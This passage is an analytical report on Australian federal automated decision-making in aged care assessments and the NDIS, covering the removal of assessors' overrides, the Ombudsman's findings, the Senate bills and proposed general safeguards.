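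Rae argued in the radio interview that a human always does the clinical assessment, and that the automated part only applies rules that have to be the same for everyone. The department also says in its papers that people with similar characteristics and needs should get the same funding.

This is a serious argument, because home support is rationed. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. If one assessor often raised levels and another never did, people with the same needs would get different amounts of help, and the first assessor's clients could use up money that others were waiting for. The concern about money is weaker at present, since an MP told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. Rae attributed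 the underspend to providers' lack of capacity.

There is little evidence that the program can do without an override. In the papers, officials expected to be asked how they knew the program would get the right result once assessors could no longer exercise clinical judgment. Their answer was that it was built on data from more than 22,000 assessments in a three-month trial that began in April 2023.

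The department had hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the trial data. Taylor Fry considered only whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a time before letting it determine funding.

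A program also guarantees less consistency than the government suggests. It gives the same result for the same answers, but two assessors may record different answers about the same person, and removing the override does not prevent this. In the first half of the trial, assessors used the tests of memory and thinking so rarely that the department had to remind them how important the tests were.

The department could also have kept the override and watched how assessors used it. It already planned to monitor overrides, and the software recorded a reason for each one. Comparing overrides across assessors would have shown whether some were much more generous than others.

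### The critics' case

The Conversation's article argues that the best way to build such a tool is to assess many people, give them care, and check whether the care led to good outcomes. No public evidence shows that anyone did this. Instead, experts used a person's answers to estimate how much support they would need. Without data on outcomes, nobody can show whether the program or an assessor who disagrees with it is closer to the truth. This undermines the government's confidence in the program, but critics also cannot show that assessors would do better overall.

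The article also claims that the errors in the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them. This claim is less persuasive, because errors in different tests can cancel out, and an assessor who overrode the program would rely on many of the same tests.

Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, has said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, has more than 150 examples of people receiving incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The general manager of Flexi Care, a Queensland provider, wrote that 37% of its requests to raise a client's level were rejected, compared with virtually none before November 2025. Providers earn more when their clients have more funding, and a system that rejected almost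 nothing may have been too generous, but the change is large enough to need an explanation.

Progressive illness is probably the hardest case for the program. Someone with motor neurone disease may manage fairly well on the day of the interview and need far more help within months, but the program's first two layers measure their current condition. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) asked the Commonwealth Ombudsman to examine the algorithm itself as well as the complaints about it. An experienced assessor would know what the diagnosis means for the coming year but cannot change the level to reflect it.

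Laura Davy, an academic at the Australian National University, argues in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that every welfare program has to balance consistency and cost against care for people with complex needs. Davy sees a wider pattern, which includes the planned disability assessment tool, of governments trying to avoid this tension by passing part of the decision to a computer.

### What the Ombudsman found

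The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in April 2026 and published his report on 26 October. He found the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He agreed that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the program's decisions. He also thought the department had not understood "key components of the legal framework it created" (Orange City Life, *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*).

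Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". The algorithm could be explained, but the department had not published enough for anyone outside to examine it. A year earlier, an official had written that the algorithm was not a black box, so independent experts could examine it, as the Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended for such systems. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that experts could use it to reproduce people's results. He found that the department had not complied with either of the Royal Commission's two recommendations on automation.

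He also found that the department had relied on trials and consultations that involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, the department had not checked that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. The missing check matters more because the program depends entirely on what the assessor records and no person reviews the result.

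SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that one family complained their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. The investigation did not establish how often the program gets people's needs wrong or test whether its results were clinically correct.

Anderson recommended changing the law to let delegates substitute a decision if the program's result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. This would cover the third row of the table above. The department noted the recommendation without accepting it. The minister makes the Rules, so the government could arguably add a criterion for exceptional cases without Parliament amending the Act.

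### The Senate bill and the department's changes

By then the Senate had voted to restore the override. The Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026 was meant to ensure that a computerised tool supports the assessor, and would let assessors depart from the tool's result where their clinical judgment showed it was inaccurate. Notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and people assessed since November 2025 could seek reassessment. The opposition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored the bill, which passed the Senate on 2 July 2026, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026).

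Labor, the governing party, opposed the bill and has a majority in the House of Representatives, which would also need to pass it. The bill had not become law by late November 2026, when a Senate committee was still calling for an immediate change to let clinicians override the algorithms. Parliament has since finished sitting for the year.

The department has made smaller changes. *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026) reports that a three-month review the government announced in June left out human oversight. On the day of the Senate vote, Rae promised a way to review decisions in extenuating circumstances, according to AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*. Under the resulting process, assessors can refer complex cases to the department.

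Egan reported in June that the department also lets assessors reopen and amend a completed assessment to correct errors. They still cannot overrule the result. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that experts in the sector consider this a workaround. The change helps when an answer was wrong, but an assessor who believes that the answers are right and the level is wrong now has a reason to adjust the answers until the level changes. Doing so would in effect override the result without a stated reason and leave a false record of the person's condition.

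The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year. In the meantime, it has introduced a priority mechanism for people with complex needs. The Senate committee was concerned that the mechanism was not flexible enough at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*, and officials said they were reviewing it.

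## Disability insurance: a program authorised to make evaluative decisions

In aged care, the Rules determine each person's funding level, so the program has no discretion. Parliament went further in August 2026 by authorising programs to make evaluative decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS).

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. Each participant has a plan with a budget, from which they or the businesses that support them claim payment. The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) runs the scheme. The law gives most decisions to its chief executive (CEO), whose staff make them as delegates. On 31 March 2026 the scheme had 774,456 participants, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026),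 a briefing for members of Parliament.

Parliament passed the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) on 19 August, and its automation provisions took effect on 27 August, the seventh day after royal assent. Much of the detailed criticism dates from May, when the government introduced the bill. The House of Representatives amended it on 1 July and the Senate on 18 August. The government summarised the amendments in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) and in *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). These summaries list only one amendment on automation, which requires the CEO to publish certain arrangements at least seven days before they start. The main objections from May therefore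 still appear to apply to the Act.

### What a program may decide

Section 59B lets the CEO arrange, in writing, for programs to take administrative action under the CEO's "oversight", the word Parliament had already used for SMS sender IDs and aged care. According to the Australian Parliament's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), this covers both whole decisions and steps towards a human delegate's decision. The Act allows programs to take actions that involve an "evaluative determination", which it defines as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind.

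Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, the Human Technology Institute's submission to a Senate committee, called this authorisation the most radical element of the bill. They knew of no earlier Australian law that explicitly authorised programs to make discretionary decisions, though the Biosecurity Act had already done so for some powers. But so far the biosecurity program only requests information from ships, while the NDIS provisions concern the money that disabled people live on.

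A program can apply only the provisions that section 59C covers. The Act lists some of these, and the minister can add, by legislative instrument, any other provision of the Act or of an instrument made under it. If the added provision involves an evaluative determination, the minister must be satisfied that adding it is "appropriate". The Act sets no stricter test, so Brennan and colleagues warn that a minister could in theory automate the whole scheme.

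The government left some provisions off the list because their computer systems might still be in design. That justifies waiting, but it doesn't explain why a minister, rather than Parliament, should add them later. The likely reason is speed, since this bill took three months to pass. Either house can disallow the minister's instrument if somebody notices a problem in time.

Some automation falls outside these rules. A note in section 59B preserves the use of programs for actions that never needed statutory authority. Brennan and colleagues give the example of plan renewals, which the government had mentioned in this context. From February 2027, when a plan is due to end, the NDIA will automatically create a new one with the same supports, less any budget reductions. Brennan and colleagues question whether a program should do this without a person considering whether the participant's circumstances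 have changed.

### The standard operating procedure

Before a program can take an action that involves an evaluative determination, section 59D requires the CEO to make a "standard operating procedure instrument" setting out "how such a determination should always be made". The CEO must first be satisfied that particular circumstances relevant to the determination are "sufficiently objective in nature to be discerned by a computer program".

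For example, an official might have to decide whether a participant had a good reason for missing a deadline. A program can use a hospital record to establish that the participant was an inpatient for three weeks, but the record does not show whether that is a good enough reason. Under section 59D, the CEO decides that question once, in advance, for everyone, and the program applies the CEO's answer to the facts it finds.

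The procedure therefore moves the judgment from the individual case to the design stage. This would ordinarily risk fettering the discretion, but a court may be slower to find this here because Parliament expressly provided for the procedure. Unusual cases can still be decided wrongly, which is why Brennan and colleagues regard the instrument as an insufficient guardrail. The instrument is also exempt from disallowance, unlike the minister's, so Parliament cannot veto the rules that replace an official's judgment. Brennan and colleagues wanted the Act to set out any objective elements that a program may decide.

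This requirement comes closer than the other provisions to requiring a named official to have technical knowledge. To be satisfied that a program can discern a circumstance, the CEO needs to know what data the program receives, how reliable the data are, and what the legal test requires. Nothing suggests that the CEO needs training in software, and staff can supply the analysis. But a CEO who signed the instrument without any information about the program would struggle to show a reasonable basis for being satisfied.

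The CEO must also take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the program does only what the CEO could validly do. As in the SMS scheme, a failure to take those steps does not invalidate the program's decisions.

### One claim, followed through

In the revised memorandum, the government uses a fictional participant called Tamara to explain the new record-keeping rules. Tamara manages her own budget and submits claims through the NDIS online portal. When the NDIA later reviews one of her claims, she produces the invoices and a schedule of service, and the NDIA confirms that the payment was valid.

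Most claims already pass through a program. In 2024 the Federal Court of Australia said that an automated online portal ordinarily processes payments within two or three days, though the NDIA can hold some claims for a manual check. If Tamara receives a support on 1 December 2026, the day the time limit for claims fell from two years to 90 days, her last day to claim is 1 March 2027. The NDIA may still accept a late claim if the CEO is satisfied that exceptional circumstances apply and that she claimed within a period that was reasonable in those circumstances.

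| Tamara's claim | What the NDIA has to decide | Could a program decide it from objective facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Made on 20 February, within the price limit | Whether the date and amount comply | Yes |
| Made on 20 February, above the price limit | Whether to refuse the claim or pay up to the limit | Yes, and the present system can only refuse |
| Made on 15 March, after a long hospital stay | Whether the circumstances are exceptional and the delay reasonable | Yes, if the procedure covers hospital stays |
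| Made on 15 March, after the death of the brother who did her paperwork | The same | Only if the CEO foresaw a case like this |

The first two claims need no judgment about Tamara. If she typed the wrong price, she can correct it and claim again, because a refusal on price does not by itself prevent another claim.

The two claims made on 15 March, 104 days after the support, depend on the exception. A program could apply the exception only if section 59C covered it and the CEO had a procedure for it. If that procedure accepted anyone who was in hospital for at least 30 days and claimed within four weeks of leaving, the program could pay Tamara in the third case. In the fourth, the program would have no field for her brother's death and, depending on its design, could send the claim to an officer or refuse it.

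Automated refusal of a late claim is harder to justify than automated acceptance. The program needs to find only one sufficient reason to accept the claim, but to refuse it properly, the decision-maker has to conclude that nothing about the person's situation is exceptional, including matters that no database records. A program that refuses every claim outside its list has in effect made a finding about all those matters. That arguably goes beyond the objective circumstances that section 59D allows a program to discern, but no court has considered the point.

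Even after the NDIA pays a claim, a participant such as Tamara may owe the whole amount as a debt if she did not keep the required records. The Senate softened this rule in August. The NDIA now has to tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a response, and explain any decision to recover it. Participants can also offer other evidence that they received the service. This is an improvement on Robodebt, whose recipients had no such explanation, but it does not help people whose claims are refused.

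### Why the government wanted it, and the objection to automated refusals

The NDIA deals with participants, families and providers thousands of times a day, and the government argues that at this volume the agency needs automation to give them efficient and timely service. The government also presents the written arrangement, the procedure and the CEO's personal duties as a way to make automation safe, consistent and transparent.

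According to the Australian National Audit Office, the NDIA paid A$41.85 billion in claims in 2023–24 and estimated that 6 to 10 per cent of this (A$2.5 billion to A$4.2 billion) could be for non-compliant, fraudulent or incorrect claims. The government says that claims made more than 90 days after a service are more likely than others to be ones that the scheme should not pay or that staff cannot verify with the participant.

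However, the checks that are easiest to automate do not cover much of this. Michael West Media reports that the NDIA's automated system checks whether the service date is in the past, whether any budget is left, and whether the claim is a duplicate. An invoice for a service that never took place could pass all three checks. According to the NDIS's *What is a manual payment review*, staff doing a manual review ask whether the claim is for an NDIS support, whether the participant's plan includes it, and whether the provider delivered it as described. They may have to contact the participant or provider to find out.

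Brennan and colleagues accept that automation could help the scheme, but they object mainly to who bears the risk. Every example of automation in the government's original memorandum involved rejecting a claim, and they argue that rejections need more human oversight because of the harm they do. They would generally not let programs exercise discretion or judgment unless doing so clearly and unambiguously benefits the person. Similarly, the Department of Home Affairs allows its programs to grant visas but not to refuse them.

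The Attorney-General's Department has doubted that sending every refusal to an official is worth the delay, because an official with no discretion must also refuse. That reasoning holds if Tamara claims late without explanation, but not if she gives a reason, because the law then requires a judgment that an official could make. A workable rule would let the program refuse claims that fail a fixed criterion and send a claim to an official whenever the claimant asks for an exception. The government argued in the original memorandum that having a program make a recommendation and a human oversee the final decision is an appropriate check. Brennan and colleagues reply that the bill's text does not require staff to have that role.

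The NDIA has described a much narrower use of automation than Parliament authorised. Its website, in a page current at 1 December, names claims and payment processing as actions that computers can automate (NDIS 2026). It says people will continue to make decisions that are complex, discretionary or need judgment, "such as on plans". The CEO could change this practice without going back to Parliament, provided the relevant provisions are on the list and the procedure and public statement are in place.

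### Only the CEO can substitute a decision

Under the Act's substitution power, the CEO can replace a program's action if satisfied that it is not "correct or preferable", so even a lawful result can be replaced with a better one. The aged care law does not allow a decision to be replaced on the ground that another would be preferable.

But section 202(2A) prevents the CEO from delegating the power, so nobody else at the NDIA can use it. Brennan and colleagues say these would be the only powers that the Act expressly forbids the CEO to delegate, and they could not find a clear reason in the original memorandum. The government describes the CEO's duties as "strong and non-delegable", which suggests it wanted one identifiable person to answer for the programs. In the SMS scheme, by contrast, Parliament kept the duty to supervise the program with the Chair but gave the power to correct decisions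 to the authority as a whole.

If a program decided a million claims and got one in a thousand wrong, the CEO would need more than four full working weeks to correct the errors at ten minutes each. Staff could prepare the corrections for the CEO to approve in a batch, but that would raise the same question as the New South Wales fines did, of how much thought can go into one approval.

Brennan and colleagues expect backlogs, and small errors that go uncorrected until they cause bigger ones. The frontline officer who notices a mistake cannot fix it. The CEO can, but rarely deals with participants and has no duty to consider a request. Brennan and colleagues want officers to be able to substitute decisions, as long as the substitution does not make a decision less accurate or replace a favourable one with a harmful one without clear justification.

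The bottleneck matters less where people can fix the problem another way, such as by submitting a corrected claim. For other decisions, the main alternative is review.

### Whether review rights become narrower

According to the NDIS's *Reviewing our decisions* (2025), a participant who disagrees with certain NDIA decisions can ask for an internal review by a staff member who was not involved in the original decision, and can then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. The government says the automation provisions do not displace these rights, and section 59B(11) provides that the substitution power does not limit any provision on review.

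Brennan and colleagues think that internal review of a program's decisions could be limited. Section 100(5A) of the NDIS Act bars the CEO from reviewing the CEO's own decisions, and the CEO cannot delegate the power to substitute a decision for the program's. Their reading is possible but not the most natural one. Internal review and substitution are separate processes, so the ban on delegating substitution need not stop staff from carrying out reviews. The risk would be greater if a program's decision counted as one the CEO had made personally, which the Biosecurity Act expressly rules out for its Director. Brennan and colleagues asked Parliament to clarify the point, which would have been easy to do.

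Disputes over refused and delayed payments can also go to court. In July 2024 one claimant applied to the Federal Court under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act. The NDIA had been holding the claimant's claims for manual checks since late June. It had paid none of them by the date of the judgment, and the court noted evidence of financial difficulty. Slow human checking can therefore also do harm.

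### What people will be told

When the law requires the NDIA to notify someone of an action taken by a program, the notice must disclose that a program took it. The CEO must publish a statement about the arrangement, and the NDIA's annual report must include information about program actions that the CEO was not satisfied with or replaced. Because only the CEO can replace an action, a low number in the report might mean that the program is accurate or that few cases reached the CEO.

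According to the department, the seven-day notice rule from July gives people time to understand how an automated process will work before it begins. A week is enough for an advocacy group to alert its members, but probably not to test the system or negotiate a change. The amendment also covers only "certain" arrangements, which the department's summary does not specify.

Brennan and colleagues had also called for the NDIA to explain the legal and factual basis of each decision, tell people when an error had affected them, and publish independent test results, including error rates. They wanted an outside body, such as the Ombudsman, to examine the CEO's operating procedures.

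Parliament provided for an independent review of the amendments. It must consider review and appeal rights and the effects on participants, though automation is not among its listed topics. The department expects the review in 2029, but the revised memorandum ties it to another review that must begin in October 2027.

### I-CAN and the dispute over plan budgets

The most contested use of automation in the NDIS is working out what support a person needs. In September 2025 the government announced a new method based on version 6 of I-CAN, a support needs assessment tool. An assessor would interview the participant using the tool, and the results would determine the plan's budget.

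In December 2025 the Guardian reported on an internal briefing to NDIA staff. An NDIA freedom of information notice quotes the newspaper's claim that human involvement in deciding support "will be dramatically reduced". As Brennan and colleagues describe the model, staff could no longer amend the funding and plan that the tool generated. An assessor who thought the result was wrong could only ask for a new assessment with different inputs.

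An NDIA spokesperson replied that I-CAN is "not an automated system", because trained and accredited assessors would conduct the assessments. Brennan and colleagues call it the very definition of one, since a person's involvement reduces automation only if that person has real power over the outcome. The spokesperson's reply addresses who collects the information, but the critics are concerned with who can change the result, and on that question they have the better argument if the model has been reported accurately. An assessor who can alter only the inputs is in much the same position as an assessor in aged care.

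The model also departs from an earlier promise that automated assessment would continue without replacing manual approvals or preventing modifications. Bill Shorten, then the responsible minister, said that the previous government's use of algorithms had taken "the human element out of it", iTnews reported in *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*.

Responding to the December report, independent MP Andrew Wilkie (2025) pointed out that the Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended more oversight of automated decisions. He accepted consistency as a goal but wanted assessments to take account of medical evidence and complex circumstances. In press reports that Brennan and colleagues cite, experts warned that nobody had tested the tool on people with a variety of disability types, including diverse forms of autism. This is a particular concern if the assessor cannot override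 the result, because the assessor may be the first to see that the tool does not suit someone.

The effect on appeals could be larger than anything in the automation provisions. In consultation papers from January 2026, the government treated the needs assessment as "an input into the decision to approve a plan" and not as a reviewable decision. On that approach, the tribunal could only order another assessment, not change the plan. In a joint statement, Disability Representative Organisations objected that this would narrow the grounds for challenging decisions. If the second assessment used the same tool and recorded the same answers, the participant could win at the tribunal and still receive the same budget.

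New tribunal cases against the NDIA rose by 77% in 2024–25, and the decision changed in 73% of cases. That rate does not apply to NDIA decisions in general, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But it shows that the tribunal has been correcting many plans and other decisions that the NDIA got wrong or could have made better.

Much of this may still change. The government had planned to introduce the new planning process in mid-2026 but now expects to begin in April 2027, and it has promised more consultation on topics including updated rules for the process. The NDIA's assurance that people will continue to decide plans does not settle the dispute, because a delegate could approve every plan and still have no power to alter the budget in it.

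A further gap arises if the NDIA treats I-CAN as a tool that helps a human decide. The automation provisions, with their notices and annual figures, might then not apply to it, because they cover actions that a program takes on the CEO's behalf. In that case, the part of the process that affects participants most would have fewer safeguards than the rejection of an invoice.

### Training staff who cannot change the result

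Brennan and colleagues ask the NDIA to provide the kind of staff training that Sacher and Santow recommended for the whole government in 2025, and to consult staff before adopting a system they will have to rely on. They are concerned about staff losing their skills and about participants, who need somebody able to raise a problem early. Georgia van Toorn, an NDIS expert quoted by the Parliamentary Library, says such systems should be designed to add to professional expertise and be flexible enough for individual circumstances.

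This is a recommendation, and the government's account of the automation provisions includes no training requirement for the CEO or staff. Training would help officers who carry out internal reviews or check claims by hand. It would help less when an officer is the first to see a program's mistake, because only the CEO can use the power to replace the program's decision.

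## Drafting rules and the proposed general law

Parliament has written different safeguards into each of the recent Acts. For example, the Chair of ACMA must take all reasonable steps to keep a program's decisions within the law, but the Secretary who uses section 6A has no such duty. No general Act requires federal agencies to follow a common pattern. An agency that wants a new authorising provision sends instructions to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the bill. The Office issues guidance on what those instructions should cover, but describes the guidance as a starting point and not as official policy.

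### Two versions of the drafting guidance

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (last updated 7 November 2025) comes close to a model provision. The Act must specify who may arrange for the program, which will be someone senior, such as a minister, secretary or chief executive. It usually also specifies who controls the program. These can be different people, such as a minister who makes the arrangement and a secretary who controls the program.

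The person who makes the arrangement usually has to take reasonable steps to ensure that a human official could validly have made the program's decisions. The Office also expected this person to have the power to replace decisions that are not the correct or preferable ones. It considered it good practice to require the person who controls the program to tell everyone affected that a program decided their case.

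The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making*, last updated on 5 March 2026, leaves out most of this detail. The Office still expects transparency requirements and safeguards, but it refers agencies to the Attorney-General's Department for the current ones.

| Subject | November 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named person with ultimate responsibility | Required | Required |
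| Who arranges for the program and who controls it | Act names the first and usually the second | Not covered |
| Reasonable steps to keep decisions valid | Usual | Ask the department |
| Notice that a program decided | Good practice | Ask the department |
| Substitution power | Expected | Ask the department, and consider how the power fits with review |
| Advice from the department | Needed if the program will exercise discretion or judgment | Needed whenever automation requires legislative authority |

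The Office gives no reason for the change, and the shorter note does not show that the government now expects less. Two months later, the government introduced the disability insurance bill, which contained a duty to take reasonable steps, a notice requirement and a power to replace decisions that are not "correct or preferable". Sending every agency to the same department could make new provisions more consistent. But advocacy groups and members of Parliament can no longer compare a bill with a published list of what the drafters expect.

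Both versions say that a "natural person" must have ultimate responsibility for the decision, and that the Act should identify this person by position or title. But both accept that the responsible party may be an entity with its own legal personality rather than a natural person. In the SMS scheme, a program's actions count as those of ACMA, a public authority, although ACMA's Chair oversees the program. Neither version tells agencies that the person they name must have technical knowledge.

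In November the Office also advised agencies that, for evaluative decisions, they might need to write standard operating procedures listing the circumstances in which an official would always be satisfied of something or would always make a particular decision. In the March version, the Office replaced this suggestion with an instruction to ask the department. Section 59D of the NDIS Act now requires a procedure of the kind described in November.

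### A duty on the person in control

The Attorney-General's Department had already published its own options for a general law in November 2024, and four of them concern human control. The department generally explained the benefits of each option in more detail than the drawbacks.

One option is to place a duty on the person who authorises or controls the program, and the department suggested two versions. The first closely follows the Director of Biosecurity's duty to take reasonable steps. The second would require the person to be satisfied that the system would be programmed to comply with administrative law.

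The department argues that the duty would clarify what good practice and general legal principles already require, and would make one person responsible for how the system is programmed. In the jobseeker case, policy staff and lawyers each relied on the other. A single official with a duty to check would have had to ask both.

The version that requires the official to be satisfied comes closer to requiring knowledge of the program, because nobody can reasonably be satisfied about a program without information on how it works. But an official could be satisfied before launch and never check again. The jobseeker program matched the law when it started in 2018 but stopped matching it in 2022. The duty to take reasonable steps is better suited to that problem, particularly if Parliament also adopts the department's suggested requirement to keep the system up to date throughout its life.

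The department's only argument against the duty was the general one that safeguards burden agencies. Carney makes the more serious criticism that the paper neglected monitoring and enforcement. The department did suggest regular internal and external audits, but it put off deciding whether a separate body should monitor agencies. If nobody outside the agency checks whether the official has taken reasonable steps, the duty depends on the official's own diligence.

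### Referring cases to a person

The department's next option is a duty to give people a way to move from the program to an officer. Someone whose information does not fit the program's rules could add details, and an officer would consider the case. The Robodebt Royal Commission regarded human intervention as one of the most effective safeguards against the failure of automated systems, and the Australian Human Rights Commission also supports it. In the disability insurance example, Tamara could explain to an officer why her claim was late.

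The department did not give a specific argument against this option, but there are at least two. First, a program can refer only the cases it recognises as unusual. An older person with motor neurone disease may give answers that fit every field of the aged care assessment, so nothing would prompt a referral. Second, letting applicants ask for an official would help only those who knew they had a reason to ask.

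Referring a case to an official also achieves little if the official can't reach a different result, as in aged care, or takes too long. The claimant who took the NDIA to court in 2024 was waiting for people to finish manual checks.

To limit the cost, the department suggested that referral might apply only to riskier uses of automation, such as discretionary decisions. That would make sense if agencies judged risk well, but an agency could have described Robodebt as low-risk because the program seemed to do arithmetic and exercised no discretion. The size of the debts and the circumstances of the people who received them would have been better indicators of risk.

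### Allowing programs to make only favourable decisions

For particularly sensitive decisions, the department considered letting the program decide only in the applicant's favour and sending every possible refusal to an official. Nobody would then lose a benefit or a visa unless a person had looked at the case. The visa system shows that this can work on a large scale.

The department objects that an official with no discretion must also refuse, but this is true only when the facts are right. An official who looks at the file might see that the program has the wrong date of birth.

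It can also be hard to say which decisions are favourable. A person given the lowest aged care classification receives some money but may need several times as much. If the law treated that decision as favourable, the rule would not protect the person. If it treated every result below the highest level as adverse, officials would have to review nearly every case.

A decision that favours the applicant may harm somebody else. ACMA's programs can only approve sender IDs, but a wrong approval could help a scammer imitate a bank. In a scheme like this, an official may need to check approvals more closely than refusals.

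### Three grounds for replacing a decision

The department also considered when an official should be able to substitute a decision. It wanted to balance finality, so that people know where they stand, against the unfairness of leaving a computer's mistake in place. It offered three possible grounds and matched each to a type of decision:

- The program's decision is incorrect. This suits fixed criteria.
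- The decision is not the correct or preferable one. This suits discretionary decisions.
- The new decision would produce a certain outcome, such as one more favourable to the person. This suits schemes in which a changed decision could easily be unfair to someone and a computer error is unlikely to give people undeserved gains.

Suppose an Act offers between A$400 and A$1,000 to flood victims who live in a declared district, and lets a program pay A$400 as the standard amount. The table shows what an official could do about three results under each ground.

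| What the program did | Incorrect | Not correct or preferable | More favourable outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread an address and refused an eligible person | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Lawfully paid A$400 to someone who lost far more than most | Nothing | Pay more | Pay more |
| Paid A$400 to someone outside the district | Withdraw the payment | Withdraw the payment | Nothing |

All three grounds let the official help the person the program wrongly refused. Limiting the power to incorrect decisions keeps lawful results final and treats people alike, but it leaves the second person with A$400. Older Australians are in a similar position when their funding level follows the Aged Care Rules but does not meet their needs.

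The "correct or preferable" ground would let the official pay the second person more, and is the same test the Administrative Review Tribunal applies. The main objection is that lawful decisions would be less settled, because an official could reopen one if they would have weighed the circumstances differently, and another official might disagree.

Allowing only more favourable decisions protects people who have already spent the money or made plans, but the public pays for mistakes in the applicant's favour unless another law allows the government to recover the money. The ground can also be narrower than the table suggests. Migration law requires both a better result and a certificate that the program was not functioning correctly, so an official applying those conditions could not pay the second person more.

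The department described protections that could make a wider power safer. Some laws already waive a debt if the person received the overpayment in good faith and repaying it would cause severe financial hardship. Others treat actions taken in reliance on an official mistake as lawful. If the flood scheme had a similar rule, a person outside the district who had spent the A$400 on bedding might not have to repay it. Adding such protections to the "correct or preferable" ground would address much of the concern about finality, at least for decisions in the person's favour.

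The department explained that most Acts do not oblige anyone to correct an error because a new decision may be pointless, for instance if the event it concerns has already taken place. It suggested a duty to consider replacing the original decision, with the official free to decline. A duty like this could have helped Mr D if it had covered the loss of his bridging visa, because someone would have had to consider the tribunal decision his lawyer sent.

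### The framework announced in July 2026

During the consultation, officials spoke with 46 organisations and received more than 40 submissions and 20 responses to a short questionnaire, according to Carney. The consultation closed in January 2025. In its November 2025 guidance, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel wrote that the department was developing legislation for a standard framework. The framework would work like the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which contains ready-made provisions that other laws can adopt.

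Under that model, the standard safeguards would apply only where an Act or a legislative instrument applied them, so existing provisions would not improve automatically. Section 6A, for example, might still impose no duty to test programs until Parliament or a minister applied the framework to it.

The Australian Government said in its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (April 2026) that the framework would be technology-neutral, so it could cover learning systems as well as rules-based programs. It also said it had accepted Recommendation 17.1, which only asks the government to consider legislating.

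On 20 July 2026 the Australian government listed a framework for automated decision-making among its AI safety priorities, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). In the announcement, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, the government promises a framework to "better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies and puts the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, in charge. The announcement does not describe the safeguards or give a date. Fraser, a legal academic at Queensland University of Technology, calls this a renewed commitment, since the Royal Commission had recommended regulation in July 2023.

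The government has some reason to take its time, because the department has to reconcile dozens of provisions, many of which treat review and the date of a new decision differently. But Parliament passed the disability insurance amendments a month after the announcement, so programs gained authority to make evaluative decisions before there were any general rules on how they should do so.

Carney doubts that safeguards at the planning stage would prevent another Robodebt, because governments under political and budget pressure are unlikely to announce a large automated savings measure early, test it and design it with the people it affects. Robodebt supports part of this argument, since the department went ahead despite what it had learned from its 2015 pilots. A legal duty to assess the risks would at least leave a record that an auditor or a court could use. Carney proposes a broader set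 of measures, including closer outside oversight of agencies.

### Kate Chaney's bill

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House of Representatives, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. It develops a framework she had proposed in March in *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (Chaney 2026). The bill would set mandatory rules for significant automated action by all federal agencies, but agencies would still need authority from another law for any automation.

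The bill would generally prevent programs from making discretionary judgments, with specified exceptions, according to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). OPAX does not list the exceptions, which determine how strong the rule is. If the bill exempts any discretion that another Act expressly gives to a program, the disability insurance provisions would be unaffected. If it exempts only decisions that benefit the applicant, the NDIA could not automatically refuse a late claim when the decision required a judgment about whether the circumstances were exceptional.

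The other main rules, as OPAX summarises them, would require agencies to:

- assess the risks before automating;
- tell people about an automated decision that affects them and explain it meaningfully;
- make sure that a person can override high-risk systems.

The aged care case shows why the override rule would need careful wording. Assessors already have an override button but are not allowed to use it to change someone's ongoing funding, so the rule would help only if it also gave officials the legal power to reach a different result.

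The bill would also create a public register of automated systems and give the Commonwealth Ombudsman power to review and audit them. This responds to part of Carney's criticism, because an outside body would not have to wait for complaints. But an audit helps only if it correctly tests whether the rules are lawful, and the Ombudsman got that wrong in its 2017 report on Robodebt.

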